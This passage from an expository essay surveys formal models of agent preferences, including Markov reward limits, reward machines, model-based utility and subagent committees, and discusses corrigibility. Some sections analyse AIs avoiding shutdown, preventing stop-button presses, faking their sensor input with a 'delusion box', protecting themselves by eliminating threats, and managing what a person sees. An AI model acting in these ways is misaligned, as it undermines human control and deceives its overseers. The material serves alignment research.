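Byrnes uses "consequentialist" more narrowly, for agents that care about the long run. If an agent always acts on preferences about the world in ten years, an observer who doesn't know which world it prefers can still guess that it will gather resources and avoid shutdown. The observer can infer much less about an agent that cares only about the next five seconds. How far ahead an agent's concerns reach therefore matters more for prediction than whether we call them consequentialist. Byrnes later replaced "preferences over trajectories" in the essay with "other kinds of preferences".

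The same commenter reported a finding by Alex Turner, who has modelled power-seeking mathematically, that preferences over histories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the warehouse robot can either let someone switch it off now or stay on and pass two junctions, turning left or right at each. Two of the four possible routes end at bay 1 and two at bay 2. There are then three end states (off, bay 1 and bay 2) but five histories (off and the four routes). If every strict ranking is equally likely, "off" ranks first in one third of the rankings of end states but only one fifth of the rankings of histories.

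This count shows that giving an agent preferences over histories is not a safeguard by itself. The agent has to prefer histories in which people stay in control. The count does not refute Byrnes's proposal, because developers do not choose rankings at random.

Another criticism was that control depends on what would happen if circumstances were different. Suppose two robots make the same movements today, and nobody presses either robot's stop button. If someone had pressed it, one robot would have stopped and the other would have carried on, so only the first was under anyone's control. On this view, people want the AI to follow a certain rule, even in situations that never arise, so their preference is over policies.

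Byrnes tried to capture this by ranking histories. The best is one where nobody presses the button, the next best is one where somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one where somebody presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter replied that this ranking gives the AI a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Byrnes then suggested scoring each history by how corrigible the AI would look to an all-knowing observer, with a low score for any manipulation.

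The commenter saw a circularity here, because a complete history includes the AI's own reasoning. Suppose the best history is one in which the AI runs tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. An AI that searches through many strategies and settles on tit-for-tat is running a different and larger program, so it cannot produce that history. Byrnes was unsure whether this objection succeeds. He said his actual proposal relies on a learned concept of control that already involves causes and counterfactuals.

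### Whether anyone defended end states alone

Byrnes wrote *Consequentialism & corrigibility* partly against Yudkowsky and Soares, who seemed to him to expect powerful AI systems to care only about the distant future. A commenter looked up the earlier technical papers on corrigibility and found that they did not assume this. One defined rewards on histories. Another defined utility on an action, an observation and a second action, which were the whole history of its three-step scenario. The commenter concluded that end-state preferences might be a simplification for thought experiments. Byrnes conceded that he had not read one of the papers. His concession weakens any suggestion that researchers failed to design a corrigible AI because they considered only end states.

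When the argument resumed in 2025, critics said that Yudkowsky usually states what his characters care about. For example, he says that Robert, the hospital administrator, cares only about the number of lives saved. They also noted that he allows someone to value feeling certain while making a decision, which is hardly a concern about the distant future. One critic said that Yudkowsky would assign utility to whole worlds, including how they unfold.

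Byrnes answered his critics by pointing to Yudkowsky's prediction that a powerful AI would look coherent to people. If utility can attach to anything in a history, no outward behaviour could count as self-defeating, so the prediction would rule nothing out. Byrnes thought Yudkowsky would agree if asked directly but had not applied the point to the rest of his thinking. His critics did not convince Byrnes, but he added a caveat to his text and stopped making the claim.

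In the most recent of these exchanges, Byrnes described his essay as a reply to the view that this line of research is doomed, not as a plan he knew would work. He had also grown somewhat more sceptical of the approach since setting out a fuller version in 2023. When one critic asked him to write down "the humans remain in control" mathematically for a toy world, he answered that nobody knows how to formalise such concepts, although human brains evidently use them.

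### A task that no reward on the current state can express

Mathematicians have made progress on a narrower problem. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually gives the agent a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action taken and perhaps the state that follows. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey in this way. One kind of task they considered is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more in total than every unacceptable one. (Their stricter standard also requires the acceptable policies to earn equal amounts.)

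They proved that some sets have no suitable reward. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A two-state version shows why. Suppose the warehouse robot moves back and forth between a bay (B) and a corridor (C) whatever it does, and can keep left (L) or right (R) in each. The workers only want it to use the same side in both places. Of the four policies, LL and RR are acceptable, and LR and RL are not.

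The value of a policy is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The robot's choice of side does not affect where it goes next, so every policy visits the bay and the corridor equally often. Let m and n be these numbers of visits, discounted in the same way as the rewards, and let r(B, L) be the reward for keeping left in the bay, and so on. Then

V(LL) = m·r(B, L) + n·r(C, L)
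V(RR) = m·r(B, R) + n·r(C, R)
V(LR) = m·r(B, L) + n·r(C, R)
V(RL) = m·r(B, R) + n·r(C, L)

The same four terms appear in the first two lines and in the last two, so

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the sum on the left would be larger. Therefore, no Markov reward can express the task. Abel and colleagues prove this for the case in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the two actions in one state turns their case into this one.

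A ranking of end states does even worse here. All four policies take the robot through the same places and leave it in the same place, so they rank equally unless the robot's choice of side leaves a trace in the end state.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers policies that may choose actions at random. It shows that a set of such policies is the complete set of best policies for some Markov reward if and only if one can list the permitted actions for each state separately, and the set contains exactly the policies that keep to these lists. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition because the permitted action in one state depends on the choice in another. A Markov reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because if mixing the three is best, playing rock every time is just as good.

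Abel and colleagues tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no suitable reward. They drew random sets for small worlds, most of them with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

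These results concern what a designer can communicate and what an observer can represent. Abel and Ho compare reward to a language's grammar and a preference over policies to its meaning. An observer who modelled the side-keeping robot with a reward that depends only on its current position would mispredict its behaviour, whatever reward values they chose. But the theorem does not show whether trained systems tend to have preferences of this kind.

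A designer can avoid the theorem's limit by using a reward with several components. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such a reward can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the robot, two components are enough if it visits both places equally often. One gives +1 for keeping left in the bay and −1 for keeping left in the corridor, and the other reverses the signs, so only LL and RR score at least zero on both.

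The drawback is that this violates independence. A coin toss between LR and RL also averages zero on both components, so it passes the test even though LR and RL each fail it. An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions never values a lottery between two options as highly as something better than both.

### The condition behind step-by-step rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) asks which preferences a Markov reward can express. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. The paper starts from preferences over lotteries between histories, where a history records what the agent observes and does.

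If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a utility function on histories represents them. Rewards are then easy to construct. The reward for each step is the utility of the history up to and including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

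For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and any two possible continuations A and B. Write t·A for the history that begins with t and continues with A. In terms of utility, the condition requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it, but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if a reward r and a discount γ exist such that

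u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h.

The side-keeping robot violates the fifth condition. In the corridor, it prefers to keep to the same side as it did in the bay. Changing its first step therefore reverses its preference between the two continuations, and no value of γ(t) from 0 to 1 allows this.

Violating the fifth condition does not by itself show that the robot is irrational. The robot can still satisfy the other four, and nobody can exploit it merely because it prefers to be consistent. A person who wants to keep a promise also has preferences that depend on whether she made one. A designer can use the fifth condition to tell when a convenient kind of reward will work, but treating it as a requirement of rationality would take a separate argument.

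The other four axioms also exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that completeness rules out goals involving values a person cannot compare, and that independence rules out some risk-sensitive goals, as in Allais's problem.

Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies rank equally if they lead to the same probabilities over histories, which bears on whether control is counterfactual. Under this assumption, a robot that would obey the stop button cannot rank above one that would ignore it if there is no chance that anyone will press it. If there is any chance of a press, the two robots produce different probabilities over histories, and a ranking of histories can then favour the obedient one. This works less well when the robot can influence the chance of a press, for example by standing where nobody can reach the button.

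### Writing the past into the state

The standard fix is to add information about the past to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state includes only current requests and deliveries, a Markov reward must give the same value to wanted and unwanted coffee. Adding an entry for "coffee requested and not yet served" solves the problem.

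The side-keeping robot needs one extra entry in its state, for the side it used at its previous stop. The state "in the corridor, having kept left in the bay" then differs from "in the corridor, having kept right in the bay", and the designer can reward the robot for matching its earlier choice. The theorem of Abel and colleagues still holds, but the task is now defined over a different set of states.

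*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general way to keep such entries. A reward machine has a finite number of internal settings. Events change the setting, which helps determine the reward. In one example, a robot earns a reward for reaching an office, but the task ends without reward if it breaks a decoration. A reward machine can handle any preference that depends only on which of a finite number of regular patterns the history fits. It cannot reward a robot for having made more left turns than right turns over an unlimited period, because the difference between the two counts may exceed any fixed number of settings.

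Storing the full history is rarely practical. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) estimates that storing histories of length H can require on the order of (S + A)ᴴ states, where S is the number of original states and A the number of actions. With ten original states, four actions and twenty steps, that is about 8 × 10²² states. The paper studies how to combine goals that discount the future at different rates, and for that problem, storing one additional number per goal is enough.

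Haskell's *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works out how little an agent needs to remember. In his model, a person chooses how much to consume in each of a limited number of periods, and their tastes depend on the past. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they stay equivalent after any further step that both could take. Under his assumptions, no smaller memory is enough to evaluate the person's preferences step by step. The same method would merge all histories in which the robot kept left in the bay and ended up in the corridor, since nothing earlier affects what it prefers to do next.

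If the state records enough of the past, every preference over histories becomes a preference over states. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined a logbook that records every event as it happens. An agent could then express any preference about the history as a preference about what the logbook contains at the end. The commenter added that the real world is full of records, and that nobody could alter all of them consistently without being noticed.

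Byrnes argues that if the AI can tamper with the logbook, it will, and it will behave like an agent pursuing an end state. If the logbook is perfect, he thinks it more helpful to say that the AI has preferences over histories and that its designers used a logbook to give it those preferences. He takes the same view of an argument from physics. If the laws of nature are reversible, the exact arrangement of atoms in 2050 determines everything that happened before, so a ranking of those arrangements can reproduce any ranking of histories. Byrnes calls this equivalence a technicality. Under it, a preference for telling the truth now would become an unfathomably complicated preference about atoms in 2050.

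People who disagree about states and histories also have to agree on what a description of a state may include. For predicting behaviour, it seems reasonable to include a small, fixed memory of the past. An observer who adds one entry for the side the robot used in the bay can predict what it will do in the corridor, but an observer who may add entries after every surprise can't predict anything. For describing the mechanism, the entry has to correspond to something the robot stores or can detect. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about end states also depends on what the description includes, because a complete record of the past would give every route its own end state.

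### Anderson and Scanlon on valuing

Rankings of states and rankings of histories are both based on the premise that to value something is, at bottom, to want certain states of affairs to come about. Some philosophers reject this premise.

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people care primarily about persons, animals and things, and that most states of affairs matter to them only because of this. Someone who visits a sick friend, for example, hopes that she will recover because he cares about her. Anderson adds that there are many ways to value something, such as love, respect and admiration, and that each calls for its own kind of conduct. Respect for a colleague, for instance, may require leaving her to make her own mistakes.

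A defender of rankings can accept all of this as an account of why the visitor has his preferences. The visitor still ranks his friend's recovery above her decline, and an observer can use that ranking to predict that he will drive her to the hospital. This reply defends using the ranking for prediction, but it does not address Anderson's claim that the ranking is not the source of his conduct, or her view of what makes his conduct rational.

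In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that to value friendship is largely to see reasons to be loyal to the friends one has. On his view, a man who betrayed one friend to gain several new ones would show that he did not value friendship. If valuing friendship meant wanting as much of it as possible in the world, the same betrayal would show how much he valued it.

A ranking by the number of friendships at the end fails in this example. A ranking of histories can do better by putting every history in which the man betrays a friend near the bottom, and philosophers have general methods for redescribing rules as goals in this way. But if he could prevent himself from betraying two friends next year by betraying one today, a ranking that counts betrayals over his whole life would favour betraying one today, while a loyal friend may still refuse. To match that refusal, the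 ranking has to treat one betrayal today as worse than two next year. Next year it has to give the same special weight to betrayals then, so the man's ranking must change over time.

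## The case for preferences over observations or the agent's own model

Rankings of end states and rankings of histories both cover things an agent may never observe. The warehouse robot learns about the bay only through its camera and other sensors, so it can never compare the bay itself with the picture it receives. One response is to model agents as ranking only what they have access to, which could be their inputs, a reward signal that arrives with those inputs, or the contents of a model they build from them.

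The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to Alexei, a video-game player who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. Alexei is outside the game, so nothing he does in it can affect his view of the screen, whereas a robot shares an environment with its camera and can cover it.

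### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box, which runs the program on the real observation and passes the result to the agent. The robot could similarly alter its input by holding a photograph of a delivered crate in front of its camera.

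Suppose the robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the camera image. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box can deliver a reward of 1 every time. Honest work is worth at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1

where the second term generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The robot therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before. If honest deliveries earn 0.9 on average, the threshold is about 91%, and if they earn 0.5, it is about 67%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

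An agent that pursues a goal may need much less confidence. Suppose the robot's goal is to see a crate in the bay, and each step of delay halves the value of seeing it. A delivery takes five steps and using the photograph takes one. The photograph is worth at least p/2 and the delivery at most 1/32, so the robot uses the photograph if p exceeds 1/16.

Ring and Orseau considered two more agents. One wants to predict its next input correctly, and it programs the box to show something monotonous. The other wants to learn as much as possible and avoids constant use of the box, because a program it wrote itself cannot teach it anything about the outside world. This agent's utility function also depends only on its history of inputs and actions. An agent that values inputs therefore deceives itself only when it can fake those inputs more easily than it can get them from the outside world.

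A robot with a photograph over its camera could still be dangerous, because it has a reason to stop anyone from taking the photograph away. Ring and Orseau also studied agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the best behaviour for a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box was exactly the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

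They describe most of their results as arguments, not proofs. They also predict behaviour from an assumed mechanism, which does not show that any real agent has that mechanism. Whether trained AI systems pursue their score or their task must be tested by experiment.

### Utility computed on a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) replied that people avoid the delusion box. His example was his own dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He judged their happiness by his belief that they were resting in the kitchen, not by anything he could see. Watching a film about unhappy dogs that evening would not have changed his judgement, because he would have known it was make-believe.

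He proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then compute utility from the model. Let h be the history of actions and observations, q the model, and z one possible course of the hidden events in the model. Then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over all z

If u(h, z) is 1 when the crate is in the bay and 0 otherwise, the sum is the model's probability that the crate is in the bay.

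Suppose driving to the bay succeeds 90% of the time, while the photograph always produces the right image but leaves the crate where it is. A robot that ranks images scores the drive at 0.9 and the photograph at 1, so it covers the camera with the photograph. A robot with Hibbard's utility function scores the drive at 0.9 and the photograph at 0, so it drives. This works only because the history includes actions as well as images, so the robot can use its model to infer that the image of the crate comes from the photograph it put up.

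One of Hibbard's examples shows a further reason for an agent not to tamper with its sensors, which is that it needs accurate observations to make good predictions. The agent observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random, and it scores a point whenever it guesses the next value correctly. With working sensors, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it averages 0.5. In an environment without chance, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe the variable, so it would lose this reason to protect its sensors, though it would still gain nothing by deceiving itself.

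Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. In both, the agent finishes learning its model before it starts to act on its final utility function, whereas he expects real agents to keep learning. If an agent keeps learning, it matters whether it judges a plan by its present model or by the model it would have afterwards. Using the later model, the robot might put up the photograph and erase its record of having done so. It would reject this plan if it used its present model, which predicts that the plan would leave the bay empty.

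Hibbard proves that the robot will not rewrite its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. But the proof applies equally to a robot that ranks images, so that robot has no reason to turn itself into one that has preferences about crates.

Hibbard's robot behaves much like one that ranks end states, but its utility still depends on its own history, because it builds its model from that history. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which description is correct. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. An observer could say that she cares about the real world, or that she cares only about her observations and intensely dislikes the observation of entering the simulation. The first account is simpler because the second has to treat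 the simulation as a special case. Finding out which one describes her actual mechanism would require examining how she works internally.

### When the model changes

A designer has to write the robot's utility function before the robot has learned its model. Hibbard therefore proposes that the designer supply a description, such as pictures of the crate, which the robot then matches to something in the model. The match may fail, or it may stop holding when the robot adopts a better model.

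de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. ("Ontology" is his word for an agent's model of its environment.) He imagines an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with a quantum model that may contain no atoms at all, and its utility function no longer refers to anything in the model.

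An agent that ranks only its inputs avoids the crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this solution, arguing that people build agents to change the environment and that any signal is only a proxy for those changes. The designer seems to face a trade-off. Replacing preferences about inputs with preferences about the model's contents removes the agent's reason to tamper with its sensors, but the new preferences may not survive a change of model.

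De Blanc suggests translating the old utility function into the new model. The agent assigns each new state the average utility of the old states, weighted by how closely each resembles the new one. A program searches for the translation that makes the two models' predictions match most closely. It translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what each model predicts the agent will see.

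He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end.

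The example is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would have given the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. That may be right, but the agent might equally have cared about being two steps from the left wall, in which case it should prefer the middle cell. Its old utility function does not determine which cell it should prefer. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

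### What preferences refer to

A similar problem arises when one agent acts for another. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) models a person as maximising expected utility over latent variables, which are things in her model that she infers and does not directly observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. She cares about their actual values, not her estimates of them. Someone who pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants the name to be there, even though she will never be able to check.

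This counts strongly against modelling people as ranking only their observations. But the variables people care about belong to their own models, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist.

Suppose the owner of the warehouse believes that a ghost lives in bay 2 and wants the robot to leave it in peace. The robot may predict badly if it plans with the owner's model, but if it uses its own, more accurate model, there is no ghost in it for her preference to apply to. Her preference about the crate causes less trouble. Wentworth points out that the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise it. He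 wants, but does not have, a general way to tell which variables in a person's model correspond to something in the world, and what they correspond to.

Asking the person what she prefers does not avoid the problem. An AI might ask her to rank pictures of possible worlds. If one world contains a genocide that never reaches the news, she may not notice it, and the AI may conclude that she minds genocides only when they are reported. This resembles the delusion box, except that the AI now has a reason to manage the person's view of the world. The AI also cannot learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people she cannot affect.

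One reviewer of Wentworth's essay proposed defining an agent's utility on a single, deliberately loose model that never changes. The agent could consider any more detailed model that came with a rule for translating its states into states of the loose one. The robot could then keep revising its physics, provided each new theory came with a rule for what counts as a crate in a bay. The loose model would have to leave room for whatever the robot might discover, and the reviewer left open what the agent should do when its observations cannot distinguish between two of the detailed models.

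### Preferences over propositions

It may be a mistake to look for complete states of the world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticises a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to every such world, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired precision. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly treats an outcome, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, as the set of all maximally specific worlds in which it occurs. If the robot's preferences had this form, its utility function would have to include a way of identifying the crate from a description of particles.

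Demski prefers the theory of Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences attach directly to propositions. The agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and it gives each one a probability P and a desirability U. If A and B cannot both be true, and at least one of them has some chance of being true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

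Suppose the robot gives "the crate arrives by the long aisle" a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 10, and "the crate arrives by the shortcut" a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 6. If these are the only routes, the desirability of "the crate arrives" is (3 + 0.6)/0.4 = 9. The same rule would apply if each proposition were divided further, for example by whether the robot startles a worker. There need not be a most detailed level, and the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that every proposition can be divided again, so they leave no complete worlds.

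Demski illustrates this with an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this utility from a full record of the days, because after any number of days without a press, the press might still come. But the agent can estimate the utility, and update its estimate, without examining an infinite future. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at first, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two.

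A reviewer found the case weak, arguing that to solve ontological crises, Demski would have to say what language the propositions are in and how observations change their desirability. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that a computer cannot calculate, and gave an example in which the estimates are no easier to calculate. If a randomly chosen computer program presses the button when it halts, no algorithm can calculate the probability of a press. Demski later admitted that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining the question of computability with that of whether preferences must be over worlds.

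The Jeffrey–Bolker theory keeps the part of the world-state view that the delusion box threatens, since a robot can prefer the proposition "the crate is in the bay" to the proposition "the camera shows a crate in the bay". It also keeps a single ranking and weighting by probability. It drops the requirement that the value of a crate in a bay derive from the values of complete worlds. End states also lose any special status, since a proposition can equally describe a route, an action or a camera image. As a theory of rationality, it restricts how an agent's preferences fit together but not what they are about, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does. Demski also finds it more believable as a description of people, who seem to him to have expectations about propositions but hardly a utility function over worlds. The theory still does not settle what the robot should do about the owner's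 ghost.

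## The case for modelling an agent as several subagents

A robot has a single ranking whether it ranks end states, histories, camera images or propositions. But a robot that has to value both speed and quiet may have gaps in its ranking. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that the natural model for such an agent is a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences.

### A committee with vetoes

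Wentworth's example is a customer who prefers a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to either alone. He won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, even for free, so he is not indifferent between them, and no utility function over toppings describes his choices.

These preferences can be modelled as those of a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni, and each can veto any trade that makes it worse off. Nobody can use this committee as a money pump, because every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before, and so does any series of these trades. If the members also value money, no series can return the committee to its original pizza with less money.

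The warehouse robot shows how the mathematics works. Let A be the fast, noisy route, B the same route made two seconds faster, and C the slow, silent one. The robot prefers B to A but has no ranking of C against either. Two members are enough to represent this:

| Member | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares mainly about quiet | A | B | C |
| Cares mainly about speed | C | A | B |

Both members rank B above A, but they disagree about every pair that includes C. The robot's incomplete ranking contains only the comparisons on which their two complete rankings agree.

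The veto protects the robot from a bad series of swaps. A robot that chose arbitrarily whenever it had no preference could swap B for C and then C for A, ending with an option it ranks below B. In a committee that holds B, the speed member vetoes the first swap. This protection comes from the rule of keeping what one has, which Wentworth adds to the incomplete ranking. The rule doesn't help the robot choose its first route.

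One could instead model the robot with a single complete ranking that agrees with all its preferences, such as A, B, C from worst to best. Wentworth objects that this treats the gap in the robot's preferences as a hidden preference. The ranking would also lead an observer to expect the robot to trade B for C, which it refuses to do.

### Adding lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person may be unable to compare some options. They suggested that utility would then have several dimensions, but they did not develop the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a theorem of this kind. If preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard conditions other than completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

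E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. The theorem requires a slightly stronger form of continuity than usual and a set of outcomes that is mathematically compact, as every finite set is.

Suppose the quiet member gives A, B and C utilities of 0, 0.2 and 1, and the speed member gives them 0.8, 1 and 0. The robot can take route A or a lottery with a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of C. The quiet member gets 0.28 from the lottery and 0 from A, while the speed member gets 0.9 from the lottery and 0.8 from A. The robot therefore prefers the lottery to A, even though it doesn't rank C against A. If the chance of B falls to 70%, the speed member gets only 0.7 from the lottery and prefers A, so the robot has no preference between the two.

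The set of utility functions is unique only in a limited sense. Suppose a third member has utilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of the other two members' utilities. It would approve everything that both of them approve, so adding it would never change a decision. Someone who observes only the robot's preferences cannot tell whether the committee has two members or three.

The theorem also does not establish that there are any members. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the set of utilities as one person's uncertainty about her future tastes, but mentions that some decision makers do consist of several agents. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that gaps in a ranking can also come from incomplete beliefs. It reports that the economist Robert Aumann, who studied the problem in 1962,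 also doubted that rationality requires completeness.

### Markets and hidden state

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Markets are the standard case of a system that nobody can reliably exploit, yet a market generally has no utility function over the goods its traders hold. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent.

For example, suppose a market has two traders who own ten apples and ten oranges between them. The apple lover values an apple as much as two oranges, and the orange lover values an orange as much as two apples. The apple lover made better bargains in the past and now has all ten apples and five oranges, while the orange lover has the other five oranges. If an outsider offers an apple in exchange for an orange, the apple lover accepts.

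Now suppose the orange lover made the better bargains and has all ten oranges and five of the apples, while the apple lover has the other five. The market still holds ten of each, but nobody accepts the outsider's offer, because the apple lover has no oranges to give and the orange lover wants at least two apples for one orange. A utility function over the market's total holdings would have to rank eleven apples and nine oranges above ten of each in the first case but not in the second.

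A market's choices depend on how goods are divided among its traders, as well as on the total amount of each good. If moving between two distributions in either direction would leave one trader worse off, the traders will never agree to move. The market therefore has no preference between the two distributions and stays in whichever it has reached, as would a committee whose members each have a veto.

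Wentworth treats other preferences that depend on the past in the same way. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. An observer can split "New York" into two states according to where she came from. She can never move directly from one of these states to the other, so they remain unranked, and a committee can represent her preferences over the enlarged set of states. As with the side-keeping robot's memory, splitting states helps the observer predict her choices only if the splits are fixed in advance.

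Evolution and market competition may select against waste, but Wentworth saw no reason why they should select against dependence on the past. He concluded that a committee could replace a utility function almost anywhere theorists use one to model an agent. His argument covered only choices with certain outcomes. He conjectured that under uncertainty the committee's members would be Bayesian utility maximisers, and called this a wide-open problem. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues does not settle it, because it covers only lotteries with known probabilities and agents with no hidden state. Wentworth later argued against his own model, saying that members who can sign contracts with one another would merge into one agent.

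### How many members a committee needs

A finite committee can represent any incomplete ranking of finitely many options, provided the ranking has no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the ranking's order dimension. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* worried that this number might be absurdly large.

Suppose a customer wants as many as possible of ten toppings and refuses to give up any of them for others. He has no ranking between a pizza with only pepperoni and one with everything except pepperoni, so some member of the committee that models him must prefer the first. That member ranks pepperoni above the other nine toppings together, so it cannot also rank mushrooms above the other nine together. Each topping therefore needs its own member, and modelling his preferences over the 1,024 possible pizzas takes a committee of ten.

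In this example the number of members is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of options. The same relation would give a world of two-state atoms one member per atom, and any faster growth would require more members than atoms. The commenter looked up what happens with random rankings. Put n options in order, let the agent prefer the later option in each pair with probability p, and add every preference that follows by transitivity. As n grows, the order dimension d almost certainly satisfies

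(1 − ε)√(log n / log(1/q)) ≤ d ≤ (1 + ε)√(4 log n / (3 log(1/q)))

where q = 1 − p and ε can be any small positive number. An agent with more gaps in its ranking needs more members. If p is one half and the options are all the arrangements of N two-state atoms, the bounds are about √N and 1.15√N. A world of 10⁵⁰ such atoms would need roughly 10²⁵ members. The commenter pointed out that this many could physically fit inside an agent but would make no sense as a model of a person.

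Another commenter replied that human preferences are nothing like a random draw. People care only a little about small changes, and they tend to value things in terms of the concepts they use to predict the world. Someone who stops believing in souls, for example, finds it hard to keep caring what happens to her soul after death. A person who cares about only two things, such as lives and beauty, can be modelled as a committee of two, however many states she cannot compare. This makes small committees plausible, but the commenter gave no estimate of how many members a real person would need.

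### From behaviour to what is inside

People often report that one part of them wants to work while another wants to stay in bed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, built a theory of the mind from such parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on multi-agent models of the mind, explains procrastination as a disagreement among subagents.

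The psychiatrist George Ainslie linked inner conflict to how people value delayed rewards. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. She prefers a reward of 8 in eleven days to one of 5 in ten days, because 8/12 is more than 5/11. Ten days later, when the smaller reward is available at once and the larger is a day away, she prefers the smaller one, because 5 is more than 8/2. Ainslie described the resulting struggle as bargaining between a person's present and future interests.

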